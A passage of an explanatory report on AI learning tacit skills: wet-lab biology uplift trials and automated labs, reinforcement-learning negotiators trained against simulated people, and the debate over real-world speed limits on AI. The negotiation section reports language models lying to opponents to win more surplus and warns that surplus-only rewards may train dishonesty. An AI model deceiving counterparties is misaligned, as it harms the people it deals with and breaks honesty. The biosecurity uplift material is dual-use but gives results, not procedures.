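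Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group's advantage in growing cells was close to statistical significance (P = 0.059), and this group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without (P = 0.025). When the researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. This count overstates the evidence because the steps follow one another, so the same people are counted many times. Using a statistical model that accounted for this sequence, the researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

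Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks after seeing the data. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from these models, but it is too imprecise to distinguish a useful effect from none.

Those models are now old. At the start, participants had OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and Anthropic's Claude 4 series, all without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. GPT-5 became available only in the last few weeks. Participants also varied a lot in how they used the models, and four in ten never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed culture might have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a movement that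 text can only describe.

The cell-growing result is especially relevant to tacit knowledge. The researchers had expected this task to be difficult because scientists traditionally learn sterile technique and what healthy cells look like from a mentor. Yet more than half of the people without AI succeeded with no mentor, though they had up to 156 hours in a real laboratory and could fail repeatedly. For this task, at least, a few weeks of real practice and some online material took the place of training with a mentor.

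### Bad advice as well as inexperience

Many people in the AI group requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports this finding from an examination of the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 56 asked for the right ones but only 12 went on to assemble the DNA, which at first suggested that most failures were due to poor manual skill.

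Only 33 of the 77 people in the AI group used the right pieces in their last attempt, and four of them used an unsuitable method. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. Planning and handling therefore both caused many failures. If everyone in the group had followed a workable plan and done as well at the bench as those 29, the success rate would have been 41% instead of 16%. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who got the plan right may also have been more careful workers.

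Choosing the DNA pieces was a purely computational problem that required no feel for materials, and the models often gave wrong advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect a new trial to find a larger benefit. A larger benefit seems likely for DNA assembly, but less likely for tasks where the advice was already sound. Nobody seems to have published a trial of similar size with 2026 models. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR, proposes running such trials about twice a year and puts the cost of the first at $1.9 million.

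### A pilot at Los Alamos and tests on paper

A smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had results in the same direction. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had only the internet, and five had both the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, one person without AI and three with it completed all three days of work. After a second attempt, the totals were three without AI and four with it. A laboratory instrument then confirmed the protein in samples from two people without AI and three with it.

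With five people in each group, a difference of one person means very little. An expert also gave hints to anyone who was stuck, so the study did not measure what novices could do alone. Its observations are more useful than its totals. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Its advice was based on what laboratory equipment is generally like rather than on the equipment in front of them. Using o1 seemed to solve that problem, though participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

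The benefit of AI looks much larger on tasks that involve no physical work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of written biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had results from experts using only the internet for four of the sets, and the novices with AI did better than those experts on three of them.

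The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did with their help. The novices therefore missed some of the available benefit even on written tasks, perhaps by asking the wrong questions or rejecting good answers. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, gives the novices' accuracy as 5% without AI and 17% with it, so most of their assisted answers would still have been wrong.

The gap between 4.16 and 1.4 shows that a high score on a written test is a poor predictor of performance at the bench. A written answer can be marked correct even if its author wouldn't know which of five similar bottles to pick up. The gap doesn't measure how much of the skill is tacit, because the written and laboratory studies used different tasks and models.

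### Can a model put tacit knowledge into words?

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued in a 2025 report for RAND, an American research organisation, that people should stop treating tacit knowledge as a reliable barrier. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) sets out their reasoning. In their view, tacit knowledge is no longer tacit once someone puts it into words. Laboratory know-how can be divided into separate abilities, and a model might be able to give spoken or written guidance on each. They conclude that evaluators should test whether models can guide a person through the steps of a real task, instead of assuming that unspoken knowledge will prevent this.

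Their main example is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian terrorist without scientific training who taught himself demanding chemistry from online sources. He repeatedly had to solve unexpected problems as he worked. The case shows that written guidance and solitary practice can be enough for some difficult work, but it doesn't show that guidance can replace practice.

There is some evidence that models can articulate what experts leave unsaid, though it comes from teaching. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), GPT-4o responded to students' mistakes using different written accounts of teachers' tacit knowledge. The responses scored higher with one model-written account than with the experts' own best effort, but two other model-written accounts were not significantly better. Responding to a student is also done in words, so this is a favourable case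 for putting tacit knowledge into words.

The bench scientists Olvera interviewed think that much of their skill is not like this. They adjust the pressure of a thumb to the liquid in the pipette, judge from a slight cloudiness whether a solution is right, and learn the quirks of particular machines. A novice without this knowledge may see experiments fail for weeks and not know why. In this view, biology is more like plumbing or surgery than mathematics, and people learn it by failing while someone more experienced watches.

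A reader who had worked with DNA replied that this was somewhat exaggerated. The reader wrote that basic coordination and knowing how to use a pipette are enough for most samples, and that first-year chemistry courses already teach students to recognize many of the misleading measurements Olvera describes. Jia and colleagues similarly point out that thousands of school and university students learn basic laboratory skills every year. They accept that expert judgement takes years, but argue that many tasks don't require it.

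The two sides disagree partly because they have different tasks in mind. The Active Site trial supports Jia and colleagues on routine handling, since most participants learned to measure small volumes and grow cells. It also gives the bench scientists some support on longer work, since very few participants completed the whole workflow. But Rodriguez and colleagues found wrong plans, so not all of these failures are evidence of missing tacit knowledge. RAND's argument is strongest for details that people could state but usually don't, which Collins calls relational tacit knowledge. Beginners still have to practise bodily skills, though a model can tell them what to practise and what success looks like.

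### Getting real experience faster

If a simulator cannot reproduce cells well enough, a model can learn from real experiments instead, provided they are done quickly. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a test of this approach with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio. GPT-5 proposed changes to improve a standard two-part procedure for copying DNA in bacteria. Human scientists carried them out and uploaded the results, and the model used the best results to propose more. Each cycle took one or two days. The scientists used fixed instructions and gave no advice on what to try.

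The model proposed 44 variants of the first part of the procedure over five rounds, and 13 variants of the second part in a single round. From the same amount of DNA, the best combination produced 79 times as many correct copies as the original procedure, and three independent repeats confirmed the gain. Fewer than 60 initial experiments were enough because GPT-5 had already learned a great deal of biochemistry from text and used the experiments to find out which of its ideas worked for this procedure.

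However, most of the improvement did not come from learning between rounds. The five rounds on the first part produced a 2.6-fold gain, while the single round on the second part produced a 36-fold gain. The study is therefore better evidence that a model can propose good experiments than that it can learn from their results. Practitioners generally avoid the change that worked in the second part because they consider the cells too fragile, but the cells survived it well. Like the belief that a laser's electrodes needed precise machining, this belief turned out to be too cautious, at least in this setting.

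The scientists measured each variant only once in the first screening. When they retested the eight most promising variants of the first part, many did worse. The best of many simulated scores can be too high for the same reason, but rerunning a faulty simulator cannot expose the error the way repeating a real experiment can.

OpenAI also reports a test in which a robot carried out the standard procedure and an early improved version. The improvement was 2.13-fold when the robot did the work and 2.39-fold when people did, so the robot's results were a good guide to which procedure was better. But the robot obtained only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as people did. OpenAI names liquid handling, temperature control and the finer points of treating cells as possible causes. A robot can therefore help a model compare procedures before it works as well as a technician, as long as its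 poorer technique affects all the procedures about equally.

In November 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported a more fully automated laboratory, AutoDNA. Its AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into a plan, write code for the instruments, run the experiment and revise the plan based on the results. EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work* (2026) says that the system uses more than 20 types of instrument and that its yields in making DNA were comparable to those experts had achieved by optimizing the process. Running several procedures at once made the work 3.2 times as fast.

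In the longest demonstration, the laboratory stored a digital message in DNA and recovered it exactly, using 11,382 hardware operations, according to 江 (2026), in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*. The result shows that the system can coordinate a very long job, though some operations could have failed without corrupting the message, because DNA storage normally relies on many copies of each strand and on error-correcting codes. Success is also unusually easy to verify in this task, since a computer can compare the recovered message with the original.

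People still did a lot of the work. They built and configured the laboratory, prepared reagents, replenished supplies, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*). The demonstrations involved DNA and similar molecules but no living cells. AutoDNA uses simulation to check its instrument code before running it. Turner suggests that this could catch an attempt to take a measurement before the sample is in the machine. Such a check requires simulating only the order of events and the state of each instrument, which are far easier to simulate than the sample.

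Automating a laboratory mostly shifts the need for tacit knowledge from the people who request experiments to those who build and calibrate the system. Someone who asks AutoDNA for an experiment need not know how to hold a pipette, because engineers have built precise handling into the hardware and told the agents what each instrument can do. Olvera points out that experts currently have to recalibrate such systems for each new kind of work. James Zou, a Stanford scientist who builds AI systems for research, told Hall that automation is still mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and becomes much harder when animals are involved.

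## Learning to negotiate against simulated people

Negotiation looks easier to practise on a computer than laboratory work. It may take days to find out that an experiment has failed, but two people can haggle over a price in minutes, and a program can immediately score how well each did. But a negotiator's success depends on what somebody else will accept. According to Collins's account of skill, this is where machines should have the most trouble.

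### A van, two limits and a date

Suppose a seller will accept $6,000 or more for a used van and a buyer will pay up to $8,000, but neither knows the other's limit. At a price p, the seller gains p − $6,000 and the buyer gains $8,000 − p. These gains always add up to $2,000, called the surplus, so the price only determines how they split it. At $7,000, each gains $1,000. If the seller's limit were $8,500, there would be no surplus, and they should not make a deal.

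Now suppose they also have to agree on a handover date. The seller would like to keep the van until the end of the month, and would have to spend $100 on a rental if the buyer took it today. Having it today is worth an extra $600 to the buyer. If they agree on $7,350 and an immediate handover, the buyer gains 8,000 + 600 − 7,350 = $1,250, and the seller gains 7,350 − 6,000 − 100 = $1,250. Both are $250 better off than before because the seller gave way on the date in return for a higher price.

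To find this deal, they have to learn something about each other's priorities. But a buyer who admits that the date is worth $600 may end up paying nearly $600 for it. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite on this problem. Roughly, when limits are private and either side may refuse, no bargaining procedure can secure every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy.

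Experience helps even with simple haggling. Bergemann and colleagues cite a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which experienced traders captured more of the surplus and patient buyers paid less. Experienced negotiators also learn things that the arithmetic of the van sale leaves out. They learn to read people, for example to tell whether a "final offer" is final, and they know when to walk away and when the other side is likely to call them back. They also know the value of a reputation, because a buyer who feels cheated over one van may not come back for the next.

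### Facebook's bargainers and Cicero

For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained neural networks to bargain in English. Two players divide some books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, and the whole collection is worth 10 points to each. The networks first learned to imitate conversations between people, then were trained by reinforcement learning to win more points.

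When both networks kept learning, their messages drifted from English. The reward depended only on the split, so any code that both networks could use worked just as well. Lewis and colleagues therefore kept one network fixed while the other learned. They also had their agents negotiate with people. The version that bargained hardest got good terms when it reached a deal, but people often preferred no deal.

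Five years later, a team at Meta, formerly Facebook, built Cicero to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate privately, form alliances and often break them. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe the agent in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. Its language model learned from messages that people had sent in online games. A separate planning component trained through self-play, with a penalty for departing too far from human play. The language model then wrote messages to support the component's plans. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than once.

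Cicero is the best evidence that practice in simulation can help a machine negotiate with people. But it learned its language from human games, and those games shaped its predictions of what other players would do. Diplomacy, the game it plays, also has fixed rules and a clear winner.

### Imitation, then a fixed opponent

Bergemann and colleagues use a similar sequence of imitation and practice, but with a model in place of the people. Their agents bargain over a single price. They send ordinary messages but make and answer offers through separate commands that a program can read, so offers don't have to be inferred from the conversation.

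For the imitation stage, the researchers had the language model DeepSeek-R1 play both buyer and seller. They split each negotiation into one example per turn, with the conversation so far as the input and the next move as the answer. They then trained two smaller Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, to reproduce the moves.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the smaller model bargained against GPT-4.1, which stayed the same throughout. It tried each case eight times with the same item and the same limits. If R is the reward for one attempt, M the average of the eight rewards and σ their standard deviation, training makes the moves in that attempt more likely when

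A = (R − M)/σ

is positive, and less likely when it is negative. Comparing attempts at the same case separates skill from luck, since even an excellent seller can't gain much from a buyer whose limit is only $100 above the seller's own. The reward included points for valid commands and consistent offers, plus the share of the surplus that the model won. That share counted as zero if there was no deal.

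Bergemann and colleagues kept the opponent fixed partly so that the same behaviour would earn the same reward throughout training, and partly to stop the two sides from adapting to each other and settling into habits that work only between them. The guarantee for self-play in zero-sum games does not apply to bargaining, which is not zero-sum because both sides lose if they miss a worthwhile deal. The fixed opponent, GPT-4.1, also bargained well enough to learn from.

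Self-play can fail even when a bargaining game has a winner and a loser. In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models by self-play on a game in which players trade resources and the one with the more valuable collection wins. The rewards in training rose, but the win rate against a fixed Gemini 2.0 model fell. Games between copies of the model had begun to end the same way every time. When every attempt earns the average reward, A is zero and the model stops learning. With extra weight given to rare outcomes, the smaller of the two trained models won 32% of its games against three outside models, compared with 21% for the best earlier method.

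The two stages of Bergemann and colleagues' training worked against each other, as these results against GPT-4.1 show:

| Measure | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals | 22% | 41% | 20% |
| Worthwhile deals completed by the 14B seller | 97% | 49% | 99% |
| Cases without a surplus in which the 8B seller accepted a loss | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |

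Imitation taught the models to hold out for better terms, but the 14B seller held out too long. Before training, it completed 97.3% of worthwhile deals and won 39.4% of the surplus in them, or 38% of all the surplus available. After imitation, it won at most about 68% of the surplus in the deals it completed, but it completed fewer than half of the worthwhile deals, so it won no more than 34% of the available surplus.

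The models then learned to close deals through reinforcement learning. A deal at a loss and a sensible refusal both earned zero for surplus, so the reward did not favour walking away. Against o3-mini, which it had not practised with, the 8B seller accepted a loss in 6.5% of the cases without a surplus, up from 4% before any training. Bergemann and colleagues propose penalising such deals and using more varied opponents. Their study was a small pilot, and a better reward might preserve what the models learned by imitation.

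### What trained bargainers learn

Later studies in 2026 report clearer gains. In August, Hua, Huang and colleagues at Microsoft used a method they call SocialRL to train a model with only 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including the one with books, hats and balls. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), they argue that training a model to be a pleasant assistant makes it a poor representative, because it tends to volunteer its user's private information and give in at the first resistance.

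The model received a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end of each negotiation. Training a separate copy for each task raised the average score from 0.389 to 0.619, about the same as GPT-5.1 but below GPT-5.5's 0.708. The gains varied a lot by task. The score rose from 0.174 to 0.838 on one buying task, but only from 0.476 to 0.503 on dividing camping supplies.

The most visible change was in buyers' first offers. After training, 78% were below the price the buyer hoped to pay, compared with 3% before. Reinforcement learning needed help to discover this tactic. On a task based on Craigslist advertisements, the untrained model opened low so rarely that there was almost nothing to reward, and it improved only after imitating examples.

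Skills transferred mainly between similar tasks. Practice on the Craigslist task alone raised the score on the other buying task from 0.174 to 0.491, but practice at scheduling meetings lowered the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.167. Hua and colleagues also had models write down what they thought the other side wanted and what it would do next. Only the accuracy of their predictions about what it would do next was related to how well they did, so anticipating the other side's actions seems to matter more in these games than knowing what it wants.

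*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, October 2026) compared four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model as sellers. Each contract had 7 to 10 terms, some of which allowed trades like the one over the van's handover date. The sellers practised against two GPT models, then faced two unfamiliar models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, in 1,152 test negotiations. A deal scored between 0 and 1, and no deal scored −0.3.

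With the same training settings for every size, the gain rose from 0.001 for the smallest model (2.3 billion parameters) to 0.078 for the largest (31 billion). This was partly due to the settings, since tripling the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, gave the 4.5-billion-parameter model a gain of 0.089. The researchers trained each version only once, and the two smaller models also have a different design, so the results do not establish a general rule about size.

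The larger sellers learned to start with a detailed proposal. At the higher learning rate, the share of negotiations in which the 31B seller named terms in its first message rose from 26% to almost 100%. Naming terms early may have helped, but the 4.5B seller had the biggest gain and named terms in its first message only 21% of the time.

Much of what the sellers gained came from the buyers. For the two larger models at the original learning rate, the buyers' losses were about 90% of the sellers' gains, and total surplus barely changed. At the higher rate, the losses were about half of the gains, so the sellers were also finding trades that increased total surplus. The reward counted only the seller's own result, so it is not surprising that the sellers learned to take a larger share as well as to increase the total.

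Training against a fixed opponent can give misleading results. Tabacof and Joglekar trained another 2.3B seller at ten times the original learning rate, and its average score rose by 0.05. But it scored 0.175 higher against the GPT buyer than against Claude, a much wider gap than for the other sellers of its size. Its language also deteriorated: 92% of its messages contained fragments of computer code, and more than half began with "I appreciate". Keeping the opponent fixed did not prevent the kind of drift Lewis and colleagues had seen, because the buyers kept negotiating however odd the messages became.

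### Students against GPT-5

Lewis and colleagues' agents and Cicero both practised in simulation and then negotiated with people, but both had also learned from human conversations. The bargainers trained in the four 2026 studies have negotiated only with other AI systems. The best recent evidence on negotiating with people comes from a general-purpose model with no special training in bargaining.

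In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, February 2026), GPT-5 negotiated with students who were finishing a business-school negotiation course. They exchanged typed messages for up to six rounds. In some negotiations, GPT-5 had extra instructions to track the other side's preferences and plan each round.

One exercise was about the price of a property, with the student as seller. In the 68 negotiations the researchers analysed, GPT-5 won 60.3% of the surplus on average, and it beat the students whether or not it had the extra instructions. The other exercise was a job offer with several terms, so both sides could gain by conceding on terms that mattered less to them. The students had just received coaching on this kind of negotiation, and GPT-5 had the extra instructions. Students won 53.8% of the surplus in 40 negotiations, a lead that could easily be chance (p = 0.27).

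Zhu and colleagues also measured how much surplus pairs of negotiators created on a similar job offer. Twenty-three pairs of students created 87% of the maximum on average. Two copies of GPT-5 created 96%, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 created 80%. GPT-5 might create less with a person, since two copies of the same model may interpret each other's messages unusually well.

These results are good evidence that a language model can compete with trained students in a short written negotiation. GPT-5 must have learned much of this from text, since nobody trained it on these exercises. All the students came from one school, though the researchers cite work finding that trained students negotiate about as well as professionals. A more important limitation is that the exercises gave each side exact values for every outcome. A real job candidate may not know how much salary they would give up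 for a better location, and a good recruiter can change their mind about it. The negotiators also didn't have to work with each other afterwards.

### How well language models imitate people

To train a negotiator without people, developers need a model that behaves like a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current models imitate customers in customer service. In the study, 451 people played customers with airline and shopping problems, and then 31 language models played the customers in the same 165 tasks. The same AI agent handled the requests in both cases.

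The simulated customers were too cooperative and too much alike. They gave all their details at the start, while people gave theirs bit by bit. When the agent made a mistake, people complained, but the simulated customers tended to adjust without complaining. The agent therefore succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people, and the simulated customers also rated it too favourably.

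The best simulator scored 76 out of 100 on a combined index of similarity to people, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. The people in this comparison were acting out written instructions, so customers with their own money at stake may differ from the simulators even more. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users in coding and writing tasks and found a similar lack of variety.

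In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm such errors do. They trained copies of a small assistant against different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the assistants while getting help with writing. One simulator was an ordinary language model told to play a user. Training against it raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in tests with that simulator. But the gain did not carry over to real people, who preferred the trained assistant to the original only 50.6% of the time.

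The other simulator was the same language model after further training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. People preferred the assistant that practised against this simulator 58.1% of the time (95% interval 54.3% to 61.8%). On a separate benchmark, using a larger model as the simulator helped if it had trained on human messages, but made no clear difference if it was only playing a role. Training the simulator on human messages helped most with creative writing and made no clear difference on mathematics and programming, where there is usually a right answer. Negotiation is probably more like creative writing in this respect, because so much depends on the other person's reactions.

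Human data does not guarantee realism, however. Zhou and colleagues included four models designed to imitate people, which scored only 47 to 67 on their index. One of them, UserLM, was trained on the same collection of chatbot conversations that Suh and colleagues used. UserLM's small size may partly explain its low score. Requests to a chatbot may also teach a model little about how an angry airline passenger behaves, and probably even less about how someone haggles over a salary.

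Excessive agreeableness is especially harmful for training negotiators because it can make the wrong tactic look best. Suppose the van's seller can ask for $7,000, gaining $1,000 if the buyer accepts, or insist on $7,800, gaining $1,800. If 98% of buyers accept the lower price, asking for it earns an average of $980. If 95% of simulated buyers accept the higher price, insisting on it earns an average of $1,710 in the simulator. But if half of real buyers take offence and leave, insisting earns an average of only $900 in practice. A seller trained in this simulator would learn to insist on the higher price, and would do so more consistently with more training.

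### Why reputation is hard to practise

In all of these training exercises, the score depends on a single negotiation, but the consequences of a real one can take years to appear. A supplier who finds out that a customer lied about a rival offer may say nothing but serve that customer last in the next shortage.

Suppose a lie earns an extra $300 today, but always comes out later and ends the relationship. Each future deal would have been worth $200, and after every deal there is an 80% chance of another. The lost deals are worth

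200 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = $800

on average, so lying is a mistake. In a simulator that stops after one deal, the same lie is simply worth $300.

The results of *PieArena* suggest that a developer who rewarded a model only for the share of the surplus it won might well be rewarding dishonesty. When language models negotiated with each other, those that lied more than their opponents tended to win slightly more of the surplus, and so did those with worse reputations. Other AI models judged both the lies and the reputations, and the pattern does not prove that lying caused the gains. Lying was often more common when price was the only issue. For example, the lie rate of OpenAI's o4-mini-high was 6% in negotiations with several issues and 47% in those about price alone.

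Developers could base part of the reward on an AI judge's rating of the negotiator's reputation. This would give immediate feedback, but the rating would be a guess about how people will feel later, and simulated customers already rate agents more generously than people do. The board game Diplomacy avoids part of this problem because a betrayed player can retaliate within the same game.

A simulator could also run ten years of contract renewals in a few minutes. Its designers would first have to know how long people stay angry, whom they tell and what makes them forgive. Records of real relationships could help, but they accumulate slowly. A purchasing manager who renews a contract once a year gets ten results in a decade, and by then the supplier's negotiator has probably changed jobs.

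## Does the real world limit how fast AI can learn?

A faster computer may not help a system learn sooner when results take years to arrive, as they do in a long business relationship. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think a similar problem affects much of the most important work. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the outside world puts a speed limit on AI. They accept that AI methods can improve suddenly, but they expect that turning a method into a product that does a particular job well will take much longer, and that such products will take decades to transform the economy.

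### The speed-limit argument

The argument assumes that some skills need feedback from real use. AlphaZero could learn chess from little more than the rules, but nobody can write down the rules of a hospital or a travel agency. Much of what an organisation knows is tacit, so Narayanan and Kapoor think a system will often have to learn it on the job. Brookings' *Why gen AI can’t fully replace us (for now)* goes further, claiming that experts must put tacit knowledge into words before AI can learn it. Racing drones are a counterexample to that claim, because they learned to fly without anyone explaining how.

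Tests on old records can be a poor substitute for real use. The health-software company Epic built a sepsis prediction tool that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so in the old records the tool could pick up the doctors' own diagnoses.

The next premise is that this feedback is slow. As self-driving cars improved, they could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, which developers used to improve the cars again. This cycle took more than two decades, while AlphaZero went through a similar one in hours. Each organisation may also have to repeat the process, because its work differs from others' or because it doesn't want to share private data.

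Finally, errors do harm, which is largely why the cycle was so slow for cars. Developers could not put a thousand times as many cars on the road after each small improvement. A botched travel booking does less harm than a crash, but few customers want to pay for a system's practice. AI companies also avoid some real-world practice. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), OpenAI said in October 2026 that it would no longer train its most advanced models on the live internet, citing "significant risks".

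Self-driving is an imperfect example because some of the delay was due to poor learning methods rather than the limits of real-world driving. For most of those two decades, developers lacked the methods and computing power behind systems such as Gigaflow. But Narayanan and Kapoor's (2025) general point in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* doesn't depend on this case. They argue that many of the limits on AI lie outside the systems, so a system cannot remove them just by improving its own design.

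### Cotra's reply

Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, questioned the first premise in a 2025 conversation with Narayanan in the magazine *Asterisk* (*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*). AI companies can easily collect data from games, programming, other simulated tasks and their own work. Cotra suggested that practice on these might teach a model how to learn, so it would need much less real experience of each new job. For example, after 10 million attempts at video games, a model might need only 10,000 real examples, instead of 10 million, to become a lawyer.

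Those numbers are only illustrative. Cotra thinks models mainly lack the general abilities to notice their own mistakes and to learn from few examples. If both abilities reached human level, models might become reliable without large amounts of data for every job. Narayanan agreed this was possible but thought it unlikely. Cotra would prefer him to be right, because harms would then appear in smaller forms first.

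People's skills do not transfer very well. David Hugh-Jones points out in *Training AI will take longer than you think* (Wyclif's Dust, 2025) that people spend years specializing, and that we know little about how tacit skill carries over even between two hedge funds. In the negotiation experiments by Hua and colleagues, practice also helped the model mainly with similar tasks, though the model was small and a larger one might generalize better.

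### What would count against Narayanan

Narayanan said he would be most convinced if somebody developed a real-world capability purely or mostly in a laboratory, such as driving a car, planning a wedding, or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client. He would also change his mind if skills transferred well from games to open-ended tasks, if simulations became truly convincing, or if an agent became reliable enough for shopping, even if it was slow and expensive. He said a general personal assistant that people wanted to use would be "a big shift".

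If we take the first test literally, drone racing had already met it. Swift beat human champions in 2023 after a correction based on only about 50 seconds of real flight. But drone racing doesn't require understanding a client, and Narayanan clearly had broader skills in mind. Gigaflow comes closer to his driving example, though its tests took place in simulation.

The evidence on assistants is also mixed. During 2025, the best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, rose from 24.5% to 72.6% (Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*). That is fast progress, but few people would trust an assistant with their money if it failed more than a quarter of simple tasks. Kapoor, Narayanan and others have since proposed measuring reliability separately because it lags behind accuracy (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). In Hong's later trial, none of the six models did real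 work to the standard expected of an employee.

Forecasting gives better evidence for Cotra. People get better at it by making predictions and waiting to see what happens. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They argued that much of the uncertainty is unavoidable and that people are already close to the limit. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares teams of the ten best AI forecasters with professionals on the forecasting site Metaculus. The AI team trailed by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The 0.26-point gap could easily be chance (p = 0.935).

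A tie is consistent with the prediction, and is roughly what we should expect if people are close to the limit. But the AI systems caught up in about a year at a skill where feedback often takes months. A year before writing *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) doubted that language models could compete with the best forecasters, but he now thinks they are close. He attributes their progress largely to better general reasoning, which suggests the kind of transfer Cotra described. However, he works with an AI forecasting company, and forecasting questions have unusually clear answers.

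In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan still said that his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems starting to improve themselves. So far, the evidence for Cotra's view is stronger for judgement that a model can express in words or numbers than for work involving clients, money or heavy machinery.

### How long learning would take

A simple model shows when a slow world matters. Let B be the time needed to build a simulator, S the time spent practising in it, N the number of real trials still needed, d the delay before each trial gives a result, and k the number of trials that can run in parallel. The total time is

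T = B + S + N × d / k.

The number of rounds of real trials is N/k, rounded up to a whole number. The following two examples use invented numbers. In the first, a system learns a laboratory procedure that gives a result the next day. In the second, it learns a joint operation whose success becomes clear only after five years.

| | Illustration 1: one-day feedback | Illustration 2: five-year feedback |
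|---|---|---|
| Building the simulator (B) | 60 days | 60 days |
| Simulated practice (S) | 2 days | 2 days |
| Real trials (N) | 200 | 200 |
| Trials in parallel (k) | 20 | 100 |
| Waiting for real results | 10 days | 10 years |
| Total time (T) | 72 days | 10 years and 2 months |

For the laboratory procedure, most of the time goes into building the simulator. Building and practice take 62 days, in which the laboratory could have run 1,240 real trials, so simulation saves time only if it replaces more trials than that. GPT-5 needed fewer than 60 initial experiments to improve a DNA procedure, which may be why it could do so without a simulator.

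Simulation can make the joint operation safer for the first patients and reduce the number of real trials, but the remaining wait is long. Surgeons could operate on all 200 patients at once and wait only five years, but then the system couldn't use the first results to improve later operations.

Developers could also look for an earlier sign of success. If a scan after six months predicted which joints would last, two rounds would take one year instead of ten. But if the scan missed joints that would fail in the fourth year, the system would learn from wrong answers, as it would with any faulty verifier.

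### The part that has to be real

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that can run in parallel. The same reasoning applies to experience. Let f be the fraction that a system must get in the real world, one piece after another, and let s be how many times faster it gets the rest in simulation. If it needs the same total experience either way, the overall speed-up is

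1 / [f + (1 − f)/s].

However large s becomes, the overall speedup cannot exceed 1/f. If f is 5%, the limit is 20, so ten years of experience would take at least six months. If f is 0.1%, the limit is 1,000, and ten years would take at least 3.65 days. Cotra's 10,000 real examples out of 10 million would also be 0.1%, though a system might collect many of them in parallel.

Once simulation is fast, making it faster hardly helps. Self-play fitted 63 years of driving into 15 hours, about 37,000 times real-time speed. At that rate, the overall speed-up would be almost exactly 20 for f = 5% and about 970 for f = 0.1%.

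Developers rarely know f in advance because it depends on what the simulator gets wrong, which they may discover only through real trials. Results from the Harvard team's simulator, for instance, barely showed how much the retractor robot needed its image mask in reality. The fraction also depends on how reliable the system has to be. Developers can probably ignore rare problems if the robot is allowed to fail once in twenty attempts, but not if the limit is once in a thousand.

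Even afterwards, the answer depends on what counts as real experience. For the self-play drivers, that could mean the 30 minutes of human driving or the 125 hours of recorded traffic used to create their starting scenes. Neither figure measures f directly, because many cars could have recorded the data at the same time.

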